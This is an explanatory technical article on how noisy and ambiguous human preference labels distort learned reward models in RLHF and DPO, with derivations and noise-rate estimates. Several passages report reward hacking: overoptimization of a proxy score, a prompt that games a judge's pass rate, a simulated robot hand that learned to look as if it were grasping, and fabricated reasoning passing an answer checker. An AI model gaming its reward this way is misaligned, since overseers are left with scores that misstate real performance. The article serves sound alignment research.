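# How noisy and ambiguous feedback widens the gap between learned and intended reward

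## What the learned reward, the intended reward and the gap between them are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method suits tasks in which people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write or define one, and it became a standard step in making chat assistants. Its weakness is that what people want affects training only through a score learned from their recorded choices. The *true reward* is the score that would rank outputs as the people giving the task intend, and usually nobody can observe it. The *proxy reward* is the learned score that training raises. Annotators misread, get tired, guess and interpret instructions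 differently. Some of that noise ends up as a difference between the two rewards, which training can enlarge.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and that recorded choice is a *preference label*. The label does not show how much better the answer was, or whether the annotator chose it for the name, the caution or the length.

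From many such labels developers train a *reward model*, usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that returns a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects these numbers to the labels:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the labels:

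loss = −ln P(annotator prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, which implies a 0.73 probability that an annotator chooses A. The loss is then −ln 0.73, or 0.31, for a label favouring A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, for a label favouring B. The less likely label also has a larger gradient. A label for A raises the score difference with a gradient of size 0.27 (the probability of the opposite choice), and a label for B lowers it with a gradient of size 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the gradients cancel and the difference stays at 1.

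So the formula already accounts for disagreement. If A really is better, 27 of those 100 labels contradict the true reward, a *noise rate* of 27% for this pair, but the learned difference is still exactly right. A high noise rate alone does not show that a reward model is wrong. The model's accuracy depends on whether the errors follow the formula and whether there are enough labels to average them out.

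Developers then train the language model against the reward model, commonly with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) that raises the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer the trained model writes, developers divide the trained model's probability of writing it by the starting model's and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If training restricts the model to a set of answers that the starting model gave one time in a hundred, and otherwise keeps their proportions, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergence is the usual measure of *optimization pressure*.

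*Best-of-N* is a simpler way to optimize that needs no training. The model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its KL divergence as ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the same expression as an upper bound, which is safer because a model that often repeats itself has fewer distinct answers to choose from. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning has a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable effect.

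Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model, because the reward can be written in terms of the language model's probabilities. Under the penalized objective, an answer's reward equals the penalty weight times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimized model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the labels, so the model's probabilities encode the proxy reward, including any errors from the labels.

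### Two measures of the gap

One measure is the *overstatement*, the average proxy reward of the trained model's answers minus their average true reward. Wahi calls this the signed proxy gap. Since a reward model may misjudge answers before any optimization begins, Wahi suggests also reporting the gap with the starting model's gap subtracted, which leaves the part that optimization added. Some papers reverse the sign. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward, so an exploited reward model gives a negative gap.

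The other measure, the *lost reward*, is the highest true reward that any model could reach at the same KL divergence, minus the true reward that the trained model gets. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute this highest reward when the reward is known. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the penalty weight, and rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this for values of λ from large to small gives the highest reachable reward at every KL divergence.

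The overstatement can be zero even when optimization loses true reward. Suppose the starting model gives four answers to a prompt equally often. One is long and correct, with a true reward of 3. The other three are wrong, one long and two short, and each has a true reward of −1. Suppose also that the reward model distinguishes answers only by length, and scores each long answer 1 and each short answer −1, which are the correct averages for the two lengths. Optimization that leaves only the long answers gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of (3 − 1)/2, which is also 1, so the overstatement is zero. But the KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2, and a model optimized for the true reward at the same divergence would give the correct answer 81% of the time and have an average true reward of about 2.2, so the lost reward is about 1.2.

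The proxy reward can also differ from the true reward without making performance worse. Wahi points out that if the proxy reward is the true reward plus a constant, its values are wrong but it still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-N loses nothing. In a less artificial case from the same paper, a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting wording that the judge tended to pass, while precision in finding defects did not change. Measured progress far exceeded real progress, but task performance did not fall. *Overoptimization*, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, is narrower than either kind of gap.

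Overstatement matters most to someone who uses the proxy score to tell whether training is working, while lost reward matters most to someone who uses the resulting model. Lost reward is harder to attribute to the labels, because part of it can come from the optimizer. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical maximum and two reinforcement learning algorithms fell well below it, even when measured by the reward they were optimizing. Another part comes from scarce data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit in an idealized model under which the gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The limit applies even when every label is correct. A fair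 test of noise therefore holds the optimizer and the number of labels fixed.

### Why raw scores cannot be subtracted

A learned reward can overstate the intended reward only if both are on the same scale, and comparisons don't provide one. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves the preference ranking.

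The size of the learned reward differences causes more trouble, because it depends on the noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier annotators by dividing every reward difference by a "temperature" before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling the temperature halves the differences, so a pair that annotators labeled correctly 90% of the time is now labeled correctly 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first set of labels learns a difference of 2.2, and one fitted to the second set learns 1.1. The order of the two answers and the true reward are unchanged, but the proxy reward of a trained model will be lower. Someone who subtracts the raw true reward from the raw proxy reward could wrongly conclude that noise had narrowed the gap.

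Shrinkage can also distort measurements of lost reward. If the penalty weight is fixed, halving all the proxy differences has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point and usually gets less true reward. This loss disappears when models are compared at equal KL divergence, because shrinkage doesn't change the proxy's ranking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that compares a model trained on the true reward with one trained on a proxy. It keeps the penalty equal and lets the KL divergence differ, so it counts shrinkage as damage even though a developer could undo it by lowering the penalty.

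Gao and colleagues normalize the rewards by shifting every reward model so that the starting model's answers average zero, and scaling the reference reward to a variance of one. They then multiply the proxy scores by the factor that makes them best predict, on held-out pairs, the reference's probabilities of preferring each answer. A single factor can correct for score differences that shrink equally everywhere, but not for the uneven shrinkage caused by *case-dependent noise*, meaning errors that are more frequent on some prompts or pairs than on others.

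Correlation can measure how closely two rewards agree even when their units differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compares rewards using a distance based on Pearson correlation, which ignores shift and scale. But a correlation describes agreement over a chosen set of outputs, and optimization changes which outputs are common, so the correlation can change too.

### Stand-ins for the true reward

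Either measure needs a true reward to compare against, so experimenters substitute something that they can compute.

In a game or simulated world, the designers have written down the reward, so a program can act as the annotator, choosing between two stretches of behaviour according to the known score. The experimenters can then measure exactly how much reward the trained agent earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. The simulated annotator makes only programmed errors, whereas a person might skim a long answer or be confused by the instructions. The game score may also be an incomplete account of what the designers wanted.

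Software can check the answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats mathematics as an exceptional case in which the gap between objective and proxy can vanish. That seems right for the final answer but doubtful for the reasoning behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a checker that sees only the result gives full reward to a lucky guess or to fabricated reasoning that ends in the correct number. Software also can't check tact, tone and usefulness, which are much of what annotators judge.

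For open-ended text, the usual substitute for the intended reward is a *gold reward model*. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human annotators to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. The large model then scored the answers that resulted from optimizing against the proxies. Their curves of gold reward against optimization pressure made the design standard, and Aouad and colleagues still use it, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Labels cost almost nothing with this design, and experimenters can add whatever noise they like.

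Gao and colleagues call the design's omission of any mismatch between the gold model's labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those annotators' approvals would have scored the trick as a success. Reward models also tend to resemble one another, so a gold model may share some of its proxy's errors, and those errors won't show up in the comparison. Gaps measured this way are therefore probably too small, though nobody can say by how much without collecting more human judgments.

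### Mistake, indifference and ambiguity

Researchers use the word noise for at least three situations that can leave the same trace in a dataset.

A *mistake* is a label that favors the worse answer when one answer is really better. For example, a cook asks how many grams are in eight ounces of flour. One answer gives 227, which is correct. The other gives 280 and adds a friendly paragraph about baking. The annotator skims and picks the second.

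*Indifference* means that the annotator has no preference, or no basis for one. For example, an annotator who must choose between two equally warm and equally short thank-you notes might click on the left one. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so the dataset records a strict preference that the annotator didn't have. If the notes really are equal, the label doesn't contradict any true preference.

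Feedback is *ambiguous* when the prompt or the labelling instructions allow several readings that rank the answers differently. For example, when someone asks for a recipe for chips, a British annotator prefers the answer about thick fried potatoes and an American prefers the one about thin crisp slices, and neither is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of disagreement in preference datasets by cause, and the causes included underspecified prompts like this one, matters of taste and errors. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes ambiguity in the instructions, where annotators must apply vague or conflicting principles, much as judges do, and decide for themselves which principles take priority.

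*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is large but hidden, such as a subtle falsehood in fluent prose. The two cases often can't be distinguished from the labels alone, because both produce votes near 50–50, and a Bradley-Terry fit treats both as small differences. In Xing's model, the labels depend only on the product of attention and true difference, so a difference of 10 that gets a tenth of the annotator's attention looks the same as a difference of 1 that gets all of it.

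Researchers also disagree about what counts as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) limits the term to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, and counts disagreement rooted in personal beliefs as signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random variation. This distinction is more useful for predicting the gap, because more labels average out random variation but not systematic variation. Ambiguity fits badly into either scheme. Until someone decides which kind of chips the question was about, the pair has no single true reward for a label to contradict, and its noise rate depends on whose interpretation is used.

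## Measuring how much of a preference dataset is noise

Nobody can observe the true reward, so nobody can count the labels that contradict it. Every estimate of a noise rate compares the labels with a substitute: an expert's choice, another annotator's choice, the same annotator's choice on another day, or a trained model's prediction. These substitutes have errors of their own, which is partly why published estimates for feedback datasets range from under 2% to nearly 50%.

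### Expert relabelling

The most direct method is to have people with more knowledge or more time relabel a random sample of pairs, without seeing the original labels, and count how often the two labels differ. Sampling error is easy to control. If the labels differ on 25% of a sample of 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points.

The method assumes that the experts are right. If they err at a rate f, independently of annotators who err at a rate e, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

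disagreement = e(1 − f) + f(1 − e)

Experts who err 10% of the time would disagree with 30% of the labels in a dataset whose real noise rate is 25%. Expertise may also be the wrong standard. A physician can tell which of two answers about a rash is accurate, but may judge poorly which one a worried parent would find clearer. Expert labels are a good substitute for the true reward only where the people who set the task would defer to the expert.

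*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth (for example, domain experts' preferences). It puts the usual noise rate at 20–40%, based on rates from earlier papers. Those rates range from 19% to 37% for human annotators on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants, and from 21% to 37% for reward models. For language models acting as annotators, they range from 15% on some MT-Bench comparisons to about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data.

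The table lists the annotator, the task and the source of each rate, but not what the rate was measured against. This omission matters most for the AI annotators and reward models. If they were compared with ordinary human labels, their rates include the humans' mistakes as well as their own. By the formula above, a perfect judge would appear to have a 25% noise rate if 25% of the labels it was compared with were wrong.

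### Agreement between annotators

Many projects have no experts but do have two or more labels for some pairs. Suppose that one answer in each pair is really better, and that two annotators each pick the worse one with probability e, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

and solving for the error rate gives

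e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. (The equation has a second solution, 84% or 75%, which doesn't apply if annotators do better than chance.) The disagreement rate is therefore higher than the error rate. The human range in the table by Gao, Alon and Metzler has a maximum of 37%, which is the disagreement rate between two annotators who agree 63% of the time. If the 37% comes from comparing annotators with each other, the error rate is nearer 25%.

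*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* advises researchers to report chance-corrected scores, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, instead of raw percentages. The correction matters when one label dominates. Two annotators who ignore the text and each call a random 90% of prompts harmless will agree on 82% of them, but their alpha will be about zero. When annotators compare two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50% and alpha is about 2A − 1, where A is the raw agreement rate. In the error model above, this equals (1 − 2e)². For these comparisons, alpha is the raw percentage on a different scale and has the same weaknesses.

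The formula's main weakness is that it assumes annotators err independently. Suppose that 20% of pairs contain a fluent falsehood that every annotator misses, and that annotators err independently 16% of the time on the rest. The real noise rate is 33%. But annotators agree on all of the misleading pairs and on 73% of the others, or 78% overall, so the formula gives an error rate of only 12%. Shared mistakes raise the noise rate but lower the estimate because they count as agreement. Strict instructions can have the same effect. *Maximizing Signal* describes how researchers who classified television violence worked hard for high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

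Uneven difficulty also makes the estimate too low. If annotators are always right on half of the pairs and guess on the other half, the noise rate is 25%, but they agree on 75% of pairs and the formula gives 15%. Collecting a third label per pair doesn't reveal the problem, because with three labels and two possible choices, the share of unanimous pairs depends only on the average agreement rate. Five labels would reveal it, because annotators would be unanimous on 53% of pairs in this example, compared with 45% if every pair had the same 15% error rate.

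There is some evidence about how annotators could come to share mistakes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 participants read pairs of answers before choosing between them. The 1,000 pairs came from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and three people judged each pair. The text was blurry except where the participant pointed the mouse. Many participants chose before they had finished reading. Participants tended to skip words near the ends of the answers, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

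Annotators who disagreed with each other read a little more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds a word against 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which suggests indecision. Those who agreed were more likely to reread. But both groups read almost the same share of the words, 57% and 58%, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality.

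Agreement is a poor test of that conclusion, because if most people stop before the last paragraph, they will all miss a false claim in it and still agree. The study compared annotators only with one another, not with verified answers, so it can't show how often this happened. Using the mouse also slowed some participants down, and people may skip more or less of the text with an ordinary interface.

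Differences of taste have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose that annotators make no mistakes, but 30% of pairs depend on a matter of taste that divides people evenly. Two annotators will agree on half of those pairs and all of the others, or 85% in total, which the formula converts to an 8% error rate. How serious this is depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal* places tasks on a scale from the directly observable, such as the length of a video, to judgements that draw on personal experience, such as whether a text is sexist. If annotators disagree about a video's length, at least one of them is wrong, but judgements that draw on experience may have no single correct label, and then there is no meaningful error rate for the formula to estimate.

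Even for one dataset, the estimated error rate depends heavily on whose labels are compared. The three annotators per pair in the reading study had an alpha of 0.25, which implies that each erred 25% of the time. They matched the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time, which at that error rate would mean that about 32% of the original labels were wrong. The Anthropic researchers who built the dataset had reported 63% agreement with their annotators. If the researchers and annotators made equally many mistakes, both erred 25% of the time. If the researchers made none, the annotators erred 37% of the time. Real differences of taste would make all of these estimates too high, and shared mistakes would make them too low.

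### Asking the same annotator again

A person with a settled preference should make the same choice each time they see the same pair. Showing an annotator some pairs twice, with enough other work in between that they forget the first showing, measures the random part of the noise without comparing annotators. It can't detect a mistake the annotator makes every time.

Repeated labels are most useful alongside a measure of agreement between annotators. Suppose annotators repeat their own choices 85% of the time but match each other only 73% of the time. Random slips on 8% of choices explain the 85%, and if they were the only source of disagreement, annotators would also match each other 85% of the time. The 12-point gap comes from lasting differences between annotators, such as taste, interpretation, or a false belief that only some of them hold.

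Few preference datasets include repeated ratings of the same item by the same person. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used numerical representations of meaning to find similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM, where people scored answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They counted a difference of 15 points or more between the two ratings as an inconsistency, and found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

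Neither figure is a noise rate for preference labels, because a score can move from 60 to 80 without changing which of two answers the person would choose. The counts also include differences that may be justified. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. The PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, the annotator had rated the worse prompt as worse by more than 15 points, which the paper's appendix classifies as consistent. By the stricter classification, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, however, a much larger pool of pairs in another appendix gives a rate of 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

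Individual cases are more persuasive than these totals. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these annotators had no preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so changing the wording or order changes their choice. On this view, pairwise comparisons are probably reliable when one response is clearly better, but much less so when they require judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

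The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same model gave the same answer to the same prompt, but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases, including the greeting, the person had no real attitude. They attributed 14 to preferences made up on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

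This classification depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. It can't reliably distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who clicked carelessly. It also covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common made-up answers are in the whole dataset.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to see whether inconsistency affects the labels a model would learn from. For each PluriHarms annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings picked at random. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators, took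 a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful (with a score of 50 as the threshold), and compared votes drawn from the low-ratio half with votes drawn from all annotators.

According to the paper's abstract, this filtering changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives the number of changed prompts as 17 but omits the total, which would have to be about 91 to match the abstract. It also reports 11 changes when only the high-ratio half of annotators voted, so some of the effect may come from dropping half of the annotators, regardless of which half.

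Changing a label doesn't necessarily correct it. Each theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so someone who distinguishes carefully between them will tend to have a higher ratio than someone who rates everything in a harmful theme at 95. Rating everything at 95 also produces a higher average. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how the ratio works. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would improve a reward model.

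They also discuss several alternative views. One is that richer noise models, with separate parameters for annotators and items, could absorb the inconsistency. They reply that a missing preference needs different treatment from an unstable one, and that the inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned permissive instead of scattering evenly. Another view is that errors average out over many labels, but they reply that systematic errors may not. A third is that the annotators were inattentive. They answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, although someone can pass a check and still lapse on the next item. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so screening annotators by background would not help.

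They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models, and that human feedback may become less important as developers use more checkable rewards and synthetic labels. In response to the objection that repeats cost too much, they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to find most people who click at random but not to rank the rest. An annotator whose real consistency is 80% could easily score anywhere between 65% and 95% on 20 repeats.

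### Estimates from a trained model

Researchers can use a model to check every label with little effort. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, an open-source tool, to estimate the noise in five datasets. Such tools train a classifier on part of the data, predict the labels of the rest, and flag the labels that contradict a confident prediction. The method assumes that a model trained on similar examples would predict the correct label.

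| Dataset | Source of judgements | Form of judgement | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | Severity of harm, 0–3 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness, 0–4 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | Overall score, 1–10 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two answers | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | Choice between two answers | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues treat the flagged share as an estimate of the noise rate and describe the high end as "severe corruption nearing 50%", though they also note that flagged samples "potentially" contain noise. The last column is probably not the share of wrong choices, because their method scores each prompt and answer as a separate sample. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 training comparisons that Gao, Alon and Metzler list for Anthropic's data, so each comparison probably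 became two samples, one labeled good and one labeled bad. When both answers are poor, a classifier that sees the better one alone will predict "bad" and flag the label "good", even though the annotator chose correctly. This could explain much of the difference between the two comparison datasets and the three rating datasets.

The SHP estimate is also hard to reconcile with another result. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, no model could be expected to match more than about 52% of them on new pairs. But Gao, Alon and Metzler list a noise rate of 26.3% for a reward model on SHP. If they measured that rate against the dataset's own labels, the model matched about 74% of them.

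A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are right, either. If a language model gives higher scores to longer answers, it will do so consistently, so the classifier will learn the same bias and few of the mistaken scores will be flagged. UltraFeedback, which was scored by GPT-4, could contain such errors even though 6% of its labels were flagged.

Flags are more useful for deciding which labels experts should check. Suppose a tool flags 39% of the comparisons in a dataset. Experts relabel a random sample of the flagged comparisons and another of the rest, and find that half of the flagged labels and a tenth of the unflagged ones are wrong. The estimated noise rate is then 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.1, or about 26%. Checking only the flagged labels would miss almost a quarter of the errors in this example, including any systematic ones that the tool's classifier had learned to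 reproduce.

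## How random mistakes change the learned reward

The simplest mistake to analyze is the *random flip*. An annotator arrives at a choice, and with probability e the dataset records the opposite one, whatever the pair. Slips of the mouse come close to this. (Coin-flip answers from indifferent annotators are a different case, because there is no true order to reverse.)

Let p be the probability that the annotator would choose A if no labels flipped. The dataset then records A either because the annotator chose A and the label survived, or because the annotator chose B and it flipped:

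observed preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With enough labels, a reward model learns the log-odds of this observed probability. If e is 0.2 and the true reward difference is 2, then p is 0.88, the observed preference is 0.73, and the learned difference is about 0.99. For the same e, a true difference of 0.5 becomes about 0.30. The observed preference can't exceed 0.8, so the learned difference for a pair can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

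| True difference | Learned, no flips | Learned, 20% flips | Learned, 40% flips | Learned, 70% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.63 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.36 | 0.40 | −0.83 |

### The order survives, with exceptions

Flips compress large differences more than small ones. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) study labels that a system flips on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. They prove that the log-odds after flipping are at most (1 − e) times the true ones. The formula above gives a tighter limit of (1 − 2e) times. At a 20% flip rate, that factor is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

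As long as e is below one half, the observed preference is above 50% exactly when p is, so the better answer in each pair is still preferred more often. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that getting this order right can be enough for training to help. If a proxy reward ranks every answer correctly, the model that maximizes it under a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the starting model, because probability moves from worse answers to better ones.

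When label flips only compress the reward differences, training often achieves nearly all the improvement that the true differences would give, not just some improvement over the starting model. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to each of two prompts, and the true reward differences are 5 and 0.5. With 20% of the labels flipped, the reward model learns differences of 1.36 and 0.30, so training puts too much weight on the less important prompt. At an average KL divergence of 0.056 nats, the trained model still gets more than 99% of the improvement that the true differences would have given.

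The order is less reliable among answers that annotators never compare directly. Suppose A is better than D by 5, B is better than D by 4, and C is better than D by 2. Annotators compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. With 20% flips, the reward model places A above D by 1.36. It places B above C and C above D by 0.99 each, which puts B above D by 1.97 and therefore above A. More labels on the same three pairs won't correct this. Without flips, the learned differences would add up correctly, and A would rank above B.

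Nishimori and colleagues assume every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting this assumption, because annotators see only a few of the answers a model could write.

Flips can also depend on the better answer's position. Suppose that the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, and that annotators never err on those pairs but err on half of the others. Nishimori and colleagues show that shuffling the positions turns these errors into random flips at the average rate, here 10%. This works if the better answer's position is unrelated to its content. One of their motivating examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. Shuffling does not remove that preference, because it depends on the text rather than the position, and a reward model that can recognize GPT-4's style will learn it.

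### The cost in labels

Subtracting e from the observed preference and dividing by (1 − 2e) recovers p. The division multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2e). Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, reaching the same precision requires 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

| Flip rate | Labels needed, compared with no flips | What 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
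| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

Under this rule, harm is mild at low flip rates and severe near 50%. A 10% flip rate removes about a third of the effective labels, which may hardly affect a project with plenty of data. Going from 40% to 45% removes three quarters of the effective labels that remained.

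The rule is most accurate for close pairs, which also need the most labels. If 55% of annotators would prefer A, it takes about 400 labels to put the observed share two standard errors above one half. If 40% of the labels are then flipped, the share drops to 51%, and the same confidence takes about 10,000 labels. If 95% would prefer A, flipping 20% of the labels raises the requirement about tenfold instead of the 2.8-fold given by the rule, but only from about one label to ten.

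Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a language model trained with a version of DPO that corrects for flips. Their guarantee assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that the logarithms of the model's probabilities depend linearly on fixed features (up to normalization), and that the starting model's answers cover those features well. The guarantee is an upper limit on the lost reward, so real training could lose less.

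In the earlier privacy paper, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected squared error of any method for learning a reward that is linear in known features. In terms of the flip rate e, this limit is proportional to 1 + e²/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.02 at 10% flips, 1.1 at 20%, 5 at 40% and 21 at 45%. Both results leave constants unspecified, so they don't give an exact number of labels, but no method can avoid the steep rise near 50%.

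Training can sometimes be improved without collecting more labels. In a test on 10,000 pairs of movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's average reward from 0.99 to 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99 with the same flip rate, so the labels evidently still held enough information, which ordinary DPO used poorly. The test was easy because the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

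### Errors that depend on the pair

In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' errors fall mostly on pairs whose true rewards are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) generalizes this by assuming only that annotators are right more often when the true difference is larger, and are never worse than chance. This preserves the order of each pair, even if the errors don't follow the logistic formula.

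Heavy Bradley-Terry noise does not permanently distort the learned reward if there are enough labels, as in the earlier case of 73 votes in 100. In one example from the paper, the rewards of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the better of two random answers only about 67.5% of the time, a noise rate of 32.5%.

The errors reveal the size of the differences. If annotators instead always recognized the better answer, and random flips then reversed 32.5% of the labels, the noise rate would be the same. But every pair would have an observed preference of 67.5% for the better answer, whether the worse one contained a clumsy phrase or a dangerous instruction. The labels would therefore show which answer was better, but not by how much.

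The paper also gives a guarantee that a model which predicts the annotators' choices well will usually match the true order, but it only applies if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. In the bell-curve example, even a perfect judge would agree with only 67.5% on average, so the guarantee doesn't apply to datasets this noisy.

Other case-dependent errors can fall on pairs with large differences. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same formula for the observed preference as before, but give each pair its own flip rate e. They estimate e from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is under the language model, and the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The link with length is plausible, given that De Langis and colleagues found that many annotators choose before they have finished reading.

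If every flip rate is below 50%, the learned reward keeps each pair in the correct order, but its scale varies with the flip rate. A true reward difference of 2 becomes 1.68 on prompts with 5% flips and 0.47 on prompts with 35% flips. A reward model trained on both groups will treat differences in the second as much less important.

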